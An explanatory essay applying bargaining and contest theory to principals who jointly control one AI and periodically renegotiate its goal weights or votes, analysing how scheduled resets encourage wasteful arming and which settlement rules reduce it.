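# Arming before renegotiation: threat capacity and the periodic resetting of shares in a jointly controlled AI

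## Sharing one AI and agreeing to renegotiate its goals

Under joint control, several parties own or direct one AI and expect it to serve all of them. These parties, which economists call principals, may be states, companies or groups of people. They have to agree on each principal's share, meaning how far the AI will serve that principal. Some proposals would have them renegotiate the shares at a date agreed in advance, which is called a reset. Resets allow an agreement to keep up with events. They also give every principal a reason to spend the preceding years building up weapons, money or AI systems of its own, so that its demands are harder to refuse. Much of that spending would only shift shares from one principal to another.

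### Two meanings of a share

A principal's share can be its weight in the AI's objective. Suppose a utility function describes what each principal wants by assigning a number to every possible outcome. With two principals, the AI chooses the actions that maximise the weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are their shares. The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for this form, which is that if the principals hold the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy (one that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off) maximises such a sum with fixed weights.

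*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) was an early attempt to apply this to AI. It considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful system together. A more everyday example is a couple who buy a domestic robot and give it conflicting commands.

Fixed weights are no longer good enough once the principals disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that Alice and Bob own and that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to an even split. In general,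 the AI multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

The principals agree on the whole schedule for changing those weights before the AI starts work, and they don't renegotiate it later. A reset renegotiates the starting weights themselves. Critch and Russell left the case that matters here to later work, in which principals keep some active control over the system after its creation.

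The cake example also shows how unevenly a share can translate into results. With fixed weights, the robot halves the cake as long as Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, so she gets half at 0.34 but nothing at 0.32. A principal near such a threshold would give up a lot for two more percentage points.

In its other meaning, a share is a number of votes over the document that states the AI's goals. AI companies already write such documents, though each company controls its own. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values the company intends its model Claude to have, and Anthropic treats the text as the final authority on that subject. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. A vote over a document affects the AI's conduct less directly than a weight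 in its objective does, because training can fall short of the text, as Anthropic acknowledges about Claude.

### A proposal with votes and a deadline

The most concrete plan for sharing an AI by votes is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill that includes a draft treaty. MacAskill defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He expects many of the plan's specifics to be wrong but includes them so that others can criticise them.

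The project would have nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would follow equity, except that companies would get none.

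Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Constraints on the AI's model spec, such as a ban on loyalty to any single country or person, count as major decisions and need two thirds of the votes. In the body of the note, major decisions also need the agreement of two thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

That omission could matter. If every unit of equity carried a vote, the US and all eight other founders together would have 67%, just above the threshold. But if companies bought the whole 23% and their voteless equity were excluded from the count, the US would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the rule about founders would then prevent it from setting the constraints on the model spec by itself.

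The treaty is also interim. Definitive arrangements would follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner, so the members would know the latest possible date when they signed. An expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. The draft does not specify which terms the definitive arrangements would change. If those terms include the vote shares, the members would have to reset the shares by the deadline. The draft has no rule for what happens if they miss it.

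### Outside options and threat capacity

A party's outside option is what it would get if the parties reached no agreement. For spouses, Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, takes this to be the payoff from divorce. The threat point is the list of all the parties' outside options. Muthoo distinguishes these from "inside" options, which are what each party gets while the disagreement lasts. For spouses, that is the payoff from staying married without much cooperation. An agreement to share an AI would need to specify what each principal gets during renegotiation, because a principal who likes the old shares can stall if the AI keeps using them until the talks succeed.

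People know that their choices now can change the threat point in later bargaining. Lundberg and Pollak (2001), in *Efficiency in Marriage*, analysed a two-earner couple deciding whether to move to another city. Suppose each spouse earns 50 now, and after the move he would earn 90 and she would earn 30. Their joint income would rise from 100 to 120. But if they divide income in proportion to earnings, her share would fall from 50 to 30, so she refuses to go. He could promise her 60 regardless of what each of them earns, which would make both better off than staying. No court would enforce that promise, though, and after the move he would have an incentive to renegotiate. So they stay, or he goes alone and the marriage ends.

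The prospect of later bargaining can stop a couple from doing something useful, but it can also make people invest too much. In *The bargaining family revisited*, Konrad and Lommerud (2000) modelled partners who choose their education separately and bargain over their time afterwards. The partners overinvest in education, and the problem may be even worse than in a model where they never cooperate. Principals who share an AI could make both mistakes. For fear of being weak at the next reset, a state might keep up a national laboratory it no longer needs and refuse to let its partners host all the data centres, however much cheaper that was.

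Threat capacity is the military, economic or AI resources that a principal can use to improve its own outside option or worsen the others'. Military capacity includes the power to attack or defend a data centre. Economic capacity includes reserves, alternative suppliers, and markets or materials that a principal can close to its partners. Muthoo gives two examples from wage bargaining, a union that builds up a strike fund this year for next year's talks and a firm that stockpiles finished goods. Margaret Thatcher's government had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union. AI capacity consists of chips, researchers and models outside the shared system. A treaty may forbid some of this, as Forethought's draft does for large training runs outside the project. The threats MacAskill lists that other countries could use against the US draw on all three kinds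 of capacity.

The difference between being able to walk away and being able to do harm cuts across these kinds. Suppose a shared AI is worth 100 to two principals together, each would get 20 without an agreement, and they split evenly what the agreement adds. Each then gets its own 20 plus half of the other 60, which makes 50. If the first principal builds enough capacity of its own to get 40 alone, the agreement adds only 40, and the first principal gets 40 + 20 = 60. It could also get 60 by keeping its own outside option at 20 and reducing its partner's from 20 to zero.

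The two methods have the same effect on the shares, but if the talks fail, the principals are left with 60 between them in the first case and 20 in the second. Capacity to walk away also tends to have some use in peacetime, since a second AI can do work and a stockpile covers accidents. A weapon aimed at a partner's data centres is much less useful then. Many assets both make it easier to walk away and threaten the partner, and a rival AI programme is probably the hardest to classify.

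### Why the date matters

If shares follow outside options and everyone knows the renegotiation date, each principal gains by building threat capacity beforehand, but all are worse off when they all do it. In the example above, if raising an outside option from 20 to 40 uses resources worth 6, a principal who does so alone ends with 60 − 6 = 54 instead of 50, and its partner drops to 40. The partner does better by building too. With both outside options at 40, they again split the AI evenly, and each ends with 44 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had built anything. Apart from any useful by-products, the combined 12 is wasted, because it was used to change who gets what and created nothing. Neither principal can do better by holding back alone, and both face the same choice at the next reset.

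A principal may also exaggerate its outside option so that the other concedes it a higher weight. Critch listed this among the problems that a workable negotiation scheme would have to solve. Building actual capacity takes more resources than exaggerating it, but is harder for the other side to dismiss. Critch and Russell also warned of an arms race between nations that fail to agree on a shared AI. Resets could create some of the same competition between nations that have already agreed to share one.

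The whole argument also depends on a separate question, which is how closely shares follow outside options. MacAskill's reasoning fits the premise well, because his initial shares reflect both outside options and threat capacity. He gives the US a majority because it dominates AI and because the most likely alternative to an international project also involves American domination. He makes the chip-supplying countries founders because they have "hard power" over AI development.

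Muthoo's account of bargaining is less favourable to the premise. He describes a seller who would get £60,000 for her house from one buyer and then receives a fixed offer from another. An offer of £59,000 does not help her, because her threat to take it is not credible. An offer above £60,000 forces the first buyer to match it. If principals bargained like that over the AI worth 100, an outside option worth 40 would gain a principal nothing, since each could count on 50 without it. A principal would have a reason to build an outside option only if it could make that option worth more than 50.

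Principals may still want resets because they cannot foresee at the start what the AI will be able to do or what they will want from it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that people often leave a contract incomplete on purpose, planning to renegotiate once they know more. Shares that were fair at signing may also become unfair, and a promise to renegotiate them can persuade parties to sign early, as it did for the satellite organisation Intelsat, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

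No group of states or companies has yet renegotiated the goals of an AI that it controls jointly, so the evidence on how much they would arm beforehand comes from models and analogies. Economists' models of contests and bargaining give exact amounts, but only for parties who calculate as the models assume. In laboratory experiments, people choose between arming and producing, but for small stakes. Cartels that divided their quotas by production capacity had far more money at risk. Intelsat's members went through a scheduled renegotiation of the kind MacAskill has in mind, though over satellites. The AI companies and states that would sign such an agreement are already building capacity very quickly, but mostly for reasons unrelated to a renegotiation, so it is hard to infer from their behaviour how much they would arm for one.

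## Contest models: how much parties spend before one renegotiation

In the earlier example, each principal only decided whether to pay 6 to raise its outside option. Real principals also decide how much to build, and the best amount depends on what their partners build. Economists analyse such decisions as contests, in which several parties spend resources to get more of something and none of them gets the spending back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives election campaigns, lawsuits, lobbying and wars as examples. If shares follow threat capacity, a reset is also a contest, and the prize is the value of the jointly controlled AI.

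### The contest function

A contest function is a formula that turns the parties' spending into shares of the prize. In the most common one, party i gets the share

sᵢ = xᵢᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

where xᵢ is what party i spends on threat capacity and n is the number of parties. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly a lead in capacity raises a party's share. When m = 1, shares are proportional to spending, so a principal that spends 60 against its partner's 40 gets 60%. It would get 69% at m = 2 and only 55% at m = 0.5. These are fractions of what the AI is worth, which can differ a lot from fractions of the votes.

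The economist Gordon Tullock used this formula in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly, without producing anything. Hirshleifer (1989, *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*) pointed out that sᵢ can be either a share of the prize or the probability of winning all of it. A party that is indifferent to risk values the two equally in advance. Treating sᵢ as a share suits a reset better, since the principals expect to divide the AI rather than fight over it.

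Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 which assumptions lead to this formula. Only spending distinguishes the parties. Each party's share rises with its own spending and falls with the others', and anyone who spends something gets something. Doubling everybody's spending leaves all shares unchanged. If one party drops out, the ratio between the remaining parties' shares stays the same. Corchón finds this last assumption debatable and uses a sports league to show that a third team can change which of two others is more likely to finish first. The assumption could easily fail among principals too, since two states might be evenly matched by themselves but not when a third state always votes with one of them.

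Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya sort the derivations of contest functions into four types and find that all four can produce the ratio form. In one type, each side's performance is its spending multiplied by random luck, and a higher m means that luck matters less. None of these derivations gives a value for m, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions for conflict. The amounts below therefore illustrate how the models work and are not forecasts for a particular treaty.

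### Spending on a fixed prize

Suppose that the AI is worth V, that a unit of capacity costs 1, and that nobody can recover the cost. A principal's net gain is then V × sᵢ − xᵢ. It keeps building until the last unit adds exactly 1 to the value of its share. If all n parties spend the same amount x, one more unit raises a party's share by m(n−1)/(n²x). Multiplying this by V and setting the result equal to 1 gives

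x = m(n−1)V/n².

With V = 100, m = 1 and two principals, each spends 25 on capacity and gets half of the AI, worth 50, for a net gain of 25. If neither had built any capacity, each would have had 50.

The principals can reach this point from a very small start. When m = 1, a principal's best reply to a partner that spends y is √(100y) − y. If one spends 1, the other does best by spending 9. The best reply to 9 is 21, the best reply to 21 is 24.8, and the replies settle at 25. A principal that then cut its spending to 24 would save 1 but lose slightly more than 1 from its share. If the partner spends more than 25, the best reply falls, to 16 when the partner spends 64 and to zero when it spends 100.

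Adding parties reduces what each one spends but increases the total. Three principals spend 22.2 each and 66.7 together. Nine, the number of founding members in MacAskill's plan, would spend 9.9 each and 88.9 together if they were equally matched and all bargained separately. The total would probably be lower under the plan itself, because one member is far stronger than the rest and several are close allies.

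The equilibrium exists only if m is at most n/(n−1), which is 2 for two parties, 1.5 for three and 1.125 for nine. Each party's net gain is V(n − m(n−1))/n², which is negative above that limit, so a party would do better to build nothing and take no share. At the limit, the parties together spend as much as the whole prize is worth. Above it, there is no single amount they can all settle on, and in the models they choose their spending at random.

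Principals will rarely have equal costs. Suppose a unit of capacity costs the first principal 1 and the second 2, perhaps because only the first makes its own chips. Under Corchón's formulas with m = 1, the first principal gets two thirds of the AI and the second gets one third. The first builds 22.2 units and the second 11.1, so each pays 22.2. The total waste is 44.4, compared with 50 when costs are equal. If the costs were 1 and 10, each would pay only 8.3. Closely matched principals waste the most because each can still hope to change the result.

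The stronger principal ends with 66.7 − 22.2 = 44.4, so it too would prefer an even split with no arming. But if its partner's costs are more than about 2.4 times its own, it gains more from the contest than from an even split. It would then have no reason to accept a ban on arming unless the deal also gave it more than half of the AI.

Somebody always arms partly because of the formula, which gives the whole prize to the first unit of capacity, however small, if nobody else has spent anything. Hirshleifer considered this a crucial flaw and proposed that shares depend on the difference between the parties' spending instead of the ratio. In one of his examples, the prize is again 100 and neither party arms. A party that built 10 units would raise its share from 50% to about 60%, spending 10 to gain 9.9. In another, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends 66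 and gets 93%, while the second spends nothing and keeps 7%.

The difference form seems more plausible for principals with little capacity, since an unarmed partner with a signed agreement doesn't lose everything when another partner buys one drone. But states and large AI companies already have a great deal of capacity, so what matters for them is how much they would gain from another unit, and either formula can make that gain large or small.

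The figure of 25 also assumes that shares depend entirely on capacity, whereas a settlement rule could reduce the effect of threats. And it assumes that principals calculate correctly, but people in laboratory contests often spend more than the equilibrium amount.

### When arming shrinks the prize

So far the AI has been worth 100 whatever the principals do. But engineers who work on a national AI programme can't also work on the shared one, and money spent on missiles can't pay for data centres. Economists call this the choice between guns (threat capacity) and butter (useful production).

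The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and arming in 1954, with little influence on other economists. Jack Hirshleifer revived the idea in the 1980s with a model in which the parties produce the prize they then contest. In a simple version presented by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two parties each have resources R. Each turns some of them into guns, G, and the rest into butter, which goes into a common pool. The contest function then divides the pool according to their guns.

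A party that builds one more gun gets a larger fraction of the pool but makes the pool smaller by one unit. It bears only its own share of that loss, which is half when the parties are equal. In equilibrium, the gain from a larger share, m/(4G) × 2(R − G), equals this loss of one half. Solving for G gives

G = mR/(1+m).

When m = 1, half of all resources go into guns. If each principal starts with 50, they produce 50 units of butter between them instead of 100, and each gets 25.

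The following table compares this with the fixed prize.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share of a party with a 10% lead | Spending by each of two parties on a fixed prize of 100 | Guns built by each of two parties with resources of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.2% | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 50 | 33.3 |

The parties arm more in the guns-and-butter model than they would for a fixed prize when a lead in arms has little effect, because a builder gives up little for each gun. They arm less when a lead has a large effect, because heavy arming leaves little butter to win. The parties always produce some butter in this model, whereas a contest over a fixed prize can use up the prize's entire value.

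Principals with unequal resources can end up with equal shares. Suppose one starts with 60 and the other with 40. With m = 1, both still build 25 guns. The richer one contributes 35 to the pool and the poorer one 15, and each takes out 25. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by neglecting production, so it puts a larger fraction of its resources into guns.

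*Cooperation, Conflict and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (Skaperdas 1992) gives a more general account of what the parties produce together. It found that conflict isn't inevitable in a single encounter, and that parties can cooperate even while one dominates the other. It also found that power tends to go to the party whose resources are less valuable in production. In the simple version with m = 1, a principal twice as productive as its partner gets only 41% of the pool, because it gives up twice as much production for each unit of arms. As in the earlier case of unequal costs, the advantage goes to whichever party gives up less to build a unit of threat capacity.

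For a shared AI, this would mean that the principal whose engineers contribute most to the system could be in the weaker position at a reset. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the richer party gets more if the parties' contributions complement each other or the parties dislike risk, and both are likely here. The model also assumes a clear distinction between guns and butter, which AI blurs.

### Why a peaceful settlement doesn't save the money

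*Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) explains why principals who expect to negotiate would still buy all this capacity. In its model, the two sides first choose how much to arm and then decide whether to settle or fight. They can make agreements about the prize but can't enforce agreements about arms. Both sides have already spent the money when talks begin, and a side that spent less bargains with a weaker threat.

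Suppose the prize is 100 and a war would destroy a fifth of it. If the sides expect to fight, each spends 20 on arms. If they expect to settle and to split equally what they save by avoiding war, each still spends 20 but ends with 30 instead of 20, because nothing is destroyed. If the settlement instead divides the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, each spends 25, which is more than they would have spent before a war. In the guns-and-butter model, however, Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that settling by the odds of winning leaves the number of guns the same as under open conflict.

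A principal can therefore spend heavily on weapons or a reserve AI that it never uses, and the spending still raises its share.

Settlement is even more expensive in two later papers. *The Social Benefit of War* (Hoffmann, 2007) drops the assumption that an agreed settlement is secure. Each side keeps its arms and could use them to seize part of what the other received, so each needs enough to deter the other. For the same prize of 100, with a fifth lost in a war, Hoffmann's formula gives spending of 35 each before a settlement if a weapon is half as effective for seizing as for defending and seizing destroys nothing. Each side ends with 15, less than the 20 it could expect from war. Something similar could happen if the winner of a larger share in the AI still had to protect the data centres that run it.

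Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, found that when one side is much stronger, the parties invest less in preparing for conflict than in preparing to bargain. Before investing, a party may then prefer conflict, even though bargaining is the efficient choice once the investments are made.

All these results assume that the principals cannot enforce limits on arms. If two equal principals could verify and enforce a limit, they could save all 50 that they waste in the basic model. Forethought's draft treaty would ban outside training runs, but that would limit only AI capacity, so members could still build up money, weapons and control over supplies. Whether total spending fell would depend on how well these replaced AI capacity as a threat.

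### Votes and thresholds

Votes change the calculation because control jumps when a principal's vote share crosses a threshold. Suppose two principals receive votes in proportion to their capacity (m = 1 for votes), and a simple majority decides everything about the AI's goals. A principal with a 10% lead in capacity gets 52.4% of the votes and complete control, leaving its partner with no control despite holding 47.6% of the votes.

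When the outcome is measured by control, such a contest has a far higher m. Hirshleifer observed that as m grows without limit, the ratio formula becomes a step, and the side that is even slightly ahead takes everything. No fixed level of spending is then stable, because each principal would want to spend slightly more than the other. There is an equilibrium, however, in which both choose their spending at random. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and one principal is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. If the other spends 30, it wins with probability 30%, and that chance is worth the 30 it spent. The same holds for every other amount, so neither can do better than to choose in the same way. Each spends 50 on average, and together they waste 100, twice as much as when value was proportional to capacity.

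Actual voting rules would probably be less extreme. Principals can't know precisely how capacity will translate into votes in the talks, so a small lead would only raise the chance of a majority. The minority might also keep some benefits that the majority couldn't vote away. Both the uncertainty and these protected benefits would lower the effective m.

The US would be close to such a threshold in MacAskill's plan. Suppose it had 52% of the votes, and the reset made votes proportional to capacity. If the other members together raised their capacity by a little over 8% and the US did nothing, its share would fall to 50% and it could no longer take ordinary decisions alone. Both sides would have a strong reason to build capacity near that point. A small member that could only go from 1% to 2% would have much less reason to do so, unless a larger coalition needed its votes.

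With two principals, a two-thirds rule moves the jumps in control to capacity ratios of two to one. Each principal can block the other as long as it has more than a third of the votes, so a 10% lead gains nothing. Spending becomes worthwhile near two to one, where a little more capacity would give the stronger principal full control or preserve the weaker one's veto. The rule should therefore discourage arming among principals that expect to stay roughly equal and encourage it among those near that ratio. The same is true of weights in the AI's objective if small changes in weight can switch what the AI does, as they did with Alice's cake.

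### Capacity that is useful anyway

A reserve AI can also do useful work in peacetime, so not all of its price is waste. How much this reduces waste depends on how the principals respond to the lower net cost.

The calculation that follows is an original extension of the basic model and not a published result. Suppose that for every unit a principal spends on capacity, by-products worth d come back to it, where d is a fraction between 0 and 1. The prize is fixed, cost and by-products both rise in proportion to spending, and d is the same for everyone. The net cost of a unit is then 1 − d, and each principal maximises V × sᵢ − (1−d)xᵢ. The same steps as before give

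x = m(n−1)V / (n²(1−d)).

Net waste per principal is (1−d)x, which equals m(n−1)V/n², as in the model without by-products. With two principals, V = 100 and m = 1, each spends 25 if the capacity has no other use, 50 if other uses recover half of the outlay, and 250 if they recover nine tenths. The net waste is 25 each in every case, because a lower net cost per unit leads the principals to build enough extra units to use up the saving.

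Corchón solves a related case in which spending adds to the prize. With m = 1, the algebra is the same, so it doesn't matter in this model whether the by-products go to the builder or into the common prize.

By-products do affect who wins if only some principals can use them. Suppose the first principal recovers half of what it spends by selling spare computing power, while the second recovers nothing. This is equivalent to the earlier case of unequal costs, so the first gets two thirds of the AI and each wastes 22.2 after any recovery. A principal with a large commercial AI industry would have an advantage at a reset even if both paid the same price for chips.

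The most important assumption is that by-products never run out. A state can use only so many reserve systems, and each additional data centre is likely to earn less than the one before. Suppose every principal would build 50 units even without a reset, because each of those units earns more than it costs. Each unit after the 50th loses slightly more than the last, so that the 60th loses about 0.10 and the 80th about 0.30. With two principals, V = 100 and m = 1 again, the reset leads each to build about 81 units instead of 50. The net waste is the sum of the losses on the extra 31 units, which is only 4.8 per principal.

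The objection is therefore strong in this version. Whenever returns diminish in this way, net waste is below the 25 of the basic model, and far below it if principals would have built most of the capacity anyway. Net waste also falls if the benefits go to outsiders, for example through published research. The builder ignores those benefits and still spends 25, but they offset some of the waste. Total capacity, however, rises whether returns are constant or diminishing.

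Building more capacity may be harmful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology such as AI. In its leading example, a contest function like the one above divides profits according to how advanced each firm is. Every advance by the leader adds to the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Like parties arming before a renegotiation, the firms build capacity partly to take a larger share from a rival, although the model includes no renegotiation. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that it may also apply to states.

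If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where advancing further would no longer be worth the risk even against a rival that stood still. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A by-product that benefits its builder can therefore put everyone else at risk, and neither version of the dual-use calculation counts that risk.

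## Models of the bargaining rule: how far a settlement rewards threats

In the basic contest model, two equal principals waste a total of 50 on an AI worth 100. That figure depends on the settlement giving each principal exactly the share set by the contest function. The principals could agree on a different rule when they sign. If a lead in capacity raised a share by only half as much, each would build half as much capacity, and the waste would fall to 25.

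### Threats that cost nothing

The mathematician John Nash set out the classic model of bargaining with threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. These commitments fix the threat point, and the parties then bargain over what an agreement would add. In Nash's solution they choose the outcome that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are what they get from the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are what they would get if both carried out their threats. If the parties can pay each other, so that an agreement is worth V in total however they divide it, the first party gets

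u₁ = V/2 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Only the difference between the two threat payoffs affects the division. A threat therefore helps the party making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more.

In the earlier example, the AI is worth 100 and each principal gets 20 if they part peacefully. Suppose the first principal threatens to disable some shared data centres if they part, which would lower its own payoff by 5 and its partner's by 15. The threat point moves from 20 and 20 to 15 and 5, and the first principal gets 55 in the settlement instead of 50. If the partner makes the same threat in return, both threat payoffs fall to zero and each principal gets 50 again.

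Nothing is wasted in either case, because the threats are only announced, and the agreement makes carrying them out unnecessary. Resources are wasted when a principal must first build whatever makes its threat possible.

Nash's model also requires the parties to be bound by their threats. Once talks had failed, the first principal would rather not disable the data centres, since it would lose 5 by doing so. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. A threat can then be something a party does while it waits for the other to give way. A principal that withholds chips from the shared AI during the talks is already carrying out its threat, so its partner has less reason to doubt it.

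### Three rules for dividing the gains

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, combined variable threats with arms that use up real resources. In their model, two parties dispute a piece of land. In the first stage, each divides its workers between making guns and farming. Nobody can enforce a limit on guns or turn guns back into labour. In the second stage, the parties divide the land by a rule both knew in advance. If they fight instead, the winner takes all the disputed land, and each side's chance of winning depends on both sides' guns.

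A party's threat payoff is the output it could expect from fighting. Each extra field adds less output than the one before, so half the land for certain is better than an even chance of all of it. Both sides therefore prefer some range of divisions to a fight. A party's ideal payoff is the most it could get within this range, when the other side receives just enough land to be willing to settle.

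Splitting the surplus gives both parties the same gain over their threat payoffs. Equal sacrifice leaves both parties the same amount short of their ideal payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its threat payoff.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose two principals divide 100 hours of a shared AI's time, and each has 100 engineers who can either work with the AI or build threat capacity. A principal's benefit is the square root of the product of its hours and the number of engineers it has left for useful work. If neither arms, each gets 50 hours and a benefit of about 71. The table applies the definitions of Anbarci and colleagues to this case, with a contest function in which m = 1. In the first column of figures, both principals have the same number of engineers doing useful work.

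| Rule | Hours for a principal with a 60% chance of winning a fight | Engineers each equal principal puts into threat capacity | Benefit to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64 | 45 | 52 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61 | 35 | 57 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58 | 27 | 60 |

Anbarci and colleagues proved that this order holds generally for parties with equal resources. Splitting the surplus leads to the most guns and the lowest payoffs, while equal sacrifice leads to the fewest guns and the highest payoffs. Equal parties each get half of the land under every rule, so their payoffs differ between rules only because of how much labour they put into guns.

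The proof compares the output lost by making one more gun with the land the gun gains. The lost output is the same under each rule, because a worker who makes guns stops producing, but the land gained differs. Under split-the-surplus, a gun raises its owner's threat payoff and lowers the rival's, and both changes directly affect the settlement. Both parties also bear the lost output, since it reduces the surplus they split. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by reducing the rival's ideal payoff, and the lost output lowers the owner's ideal payoff.

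Diminishing returns make that indirect effect smaller. Suppose the two principals in the example are evenly matched and all their engineers are still available for work. One more percentage point in the chance of winning widens the gap between their threat payoffs by 2, but the gap between their ideal payoffs by only about 1.15. At its ideal payoff, a principal already has 75 of the 100 hours, so an hour more or less makes little difference to it.

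Anbarci and colleagues treat these rules as norms against threats, with equal sacrifice as the strongest. Governments often condemn the threat of force while continuing to arm. On this account, their condemnations may do some good, though they can look hypocritical, if they help sustain a way of settling disputes in which arms count for less.

The ranking may not hold when the parties differ a great deal, because one of them may do better under a rule that makes the other worse off, leaving no rule that is best for both. In the simulations, this happened only when the differences were substantial, and neither split-the-surplus nor Kalai-Smorodinsky was ever best for both sides. A plan like MacAskill's, with one member far ahead of the others, could well involve differences that large.

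The ranking also disappears if the parties can transfer benefits to each other one for one, for example in money. A party's ideal payoff is then the total minus the other's threat payoff, and equal sacrifice gives the same division as splitting the surplus. So a treaty that allowed unlimited side payments could lose the advantage of the gentler rule.

### When working together is worth enough

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) adds trade to this kind of model. Two countries each turn part of their resources into guns and pool the rest. They then divide the pool, make different goods, and trade. A war would end the trade, so the harm it would do depends on how badly each country needs the other's good. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when one good is a poor replacement for the other.

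When σ is 2 or less, half of the pool with trade is worth at least as much as the whole pool without it, so a country choosing entirely for itself would leave its partner a good part of the resource. Its ideal payoff then no longer depends on either country's guns, and under equal sacrifice neither country builds any. Splitting the surplus can also support peace without arms when σ is between 1.5 and 2, but in a second equilibrium both countries arm. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, however large the gains from trade.

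Suppose each country starts with 50 units and σ is exactly 2. By the paper's formulas, each builds no guns under equal sacrifice, 10 under Nash bargaining, and either none or 16.7 if they split the surplus. Each would build 25 if it expected war. When σ is above 2, countries arm under all three rules, and the number of guns they build under Nash bargaining falls between the other two.

Principals who share an AI would resemble these countries if each supplied something the other couldn't, such as chips from one and data or researchers from the other. Two principals that each had a complete AI industry would have less to lose from a break-up. The result gives some reason to keep contributions specialised, but a state that fears the next reset has the opposite incentive, like the partners who refuse to let one country host all the data centres.

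The model covers a single negotiation. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that its conclusions may not hold in a longer relationship, because the victor of a war might not have to arm again. A principal that expected a reset every few years might weigh one fight against arming before every reset.

### The threat weight

None of these rules has a setting that a treaty could simply turn down. A linear rule does. Let each principal's new share be

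sᵢ = λ × (its contest share) + (1 − λ) × fᵢ,

where the contest share comes from the contest function and fᵢ is a fixed share that doesn't depend on what anyone has built. The fixed shares add up to 1. The threat weight, λ, is the fraction of each new share that follows relative threat capacity, from 0 to 1.

An extra unit of capacity now raises a share by only λ times as much as before. Equal principals therefore each spend

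x = λm(n−1)V/n².

With V = 100, two principals and m = 1, each principal wastes 25λ, for a total of 50λ. The total is 50 at λ = 1, 25 at λ = 0.5 and 10 at λ = 0.2. The fixed shares don't affect these amounts. A principal with a fixed share of 70% has the same reason to build another unit as a partner with 30%, as long as their costs are equal and neither would rather leave.

Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, analysed this rule for two parties with equal fixed shares. They call λ = 0 a "cross-my-heart" society, borrowing the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase for people who can rely on each other's promises. When λ = 1, the shares depend only on arms.

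Ordinary bargaining lies between the two. Suppose a fraction φ of the prize would survive a fight. A party with a chance p of winning can expect φp of the prize from fighting, and an agreement saves the remaining 1 − φ, which the parties split equally. The party's share is therefore φp + (1 − φ)/2, and the threat weight λ equals φ. In the earlier example, a war would destroy a fifth of a prize of 100, so λ is 0.8 and each side spends 20 when it expects to settle. The more a fight would destroy, the lower the threat weight, because more of the prize is split equally.

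A treaty can also reduce the amount at stake. If a fraction r of the prize is secure whatever happens at the reset, the two parties spend 50λ(1 − r) on arms instead of 50λ. Protecting half of the AI's value, for instance through uses guaranteed to every principal, would halve this waste. But the parties tend to invest too little in such protection, because one that pays for stronger institutions gets only part of the joint saving on arms. The incentive to invest is also weaker when λ is low, since there is less arming to prevent.

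### Why a strong principal might stay

A treaty that sets λ = 0 must still give each principal at least its outside option, or a strong principal will leave. This participation constraint does not require shares to rise with every increase in power.

If each principal could get 20 alone and the shared AI is worth 100, both would accept any division that gives the first between 20 and 80. A fixed rule can set the first principal's share at 50 and keep it there. If the first principal then spends 6 to raise its outside option to 40, the range narrows to between 40 and 80. Its share stays at 50 because that is still within the range, so it gains nothing from the spending, as in Muthoo's example of the house sale.

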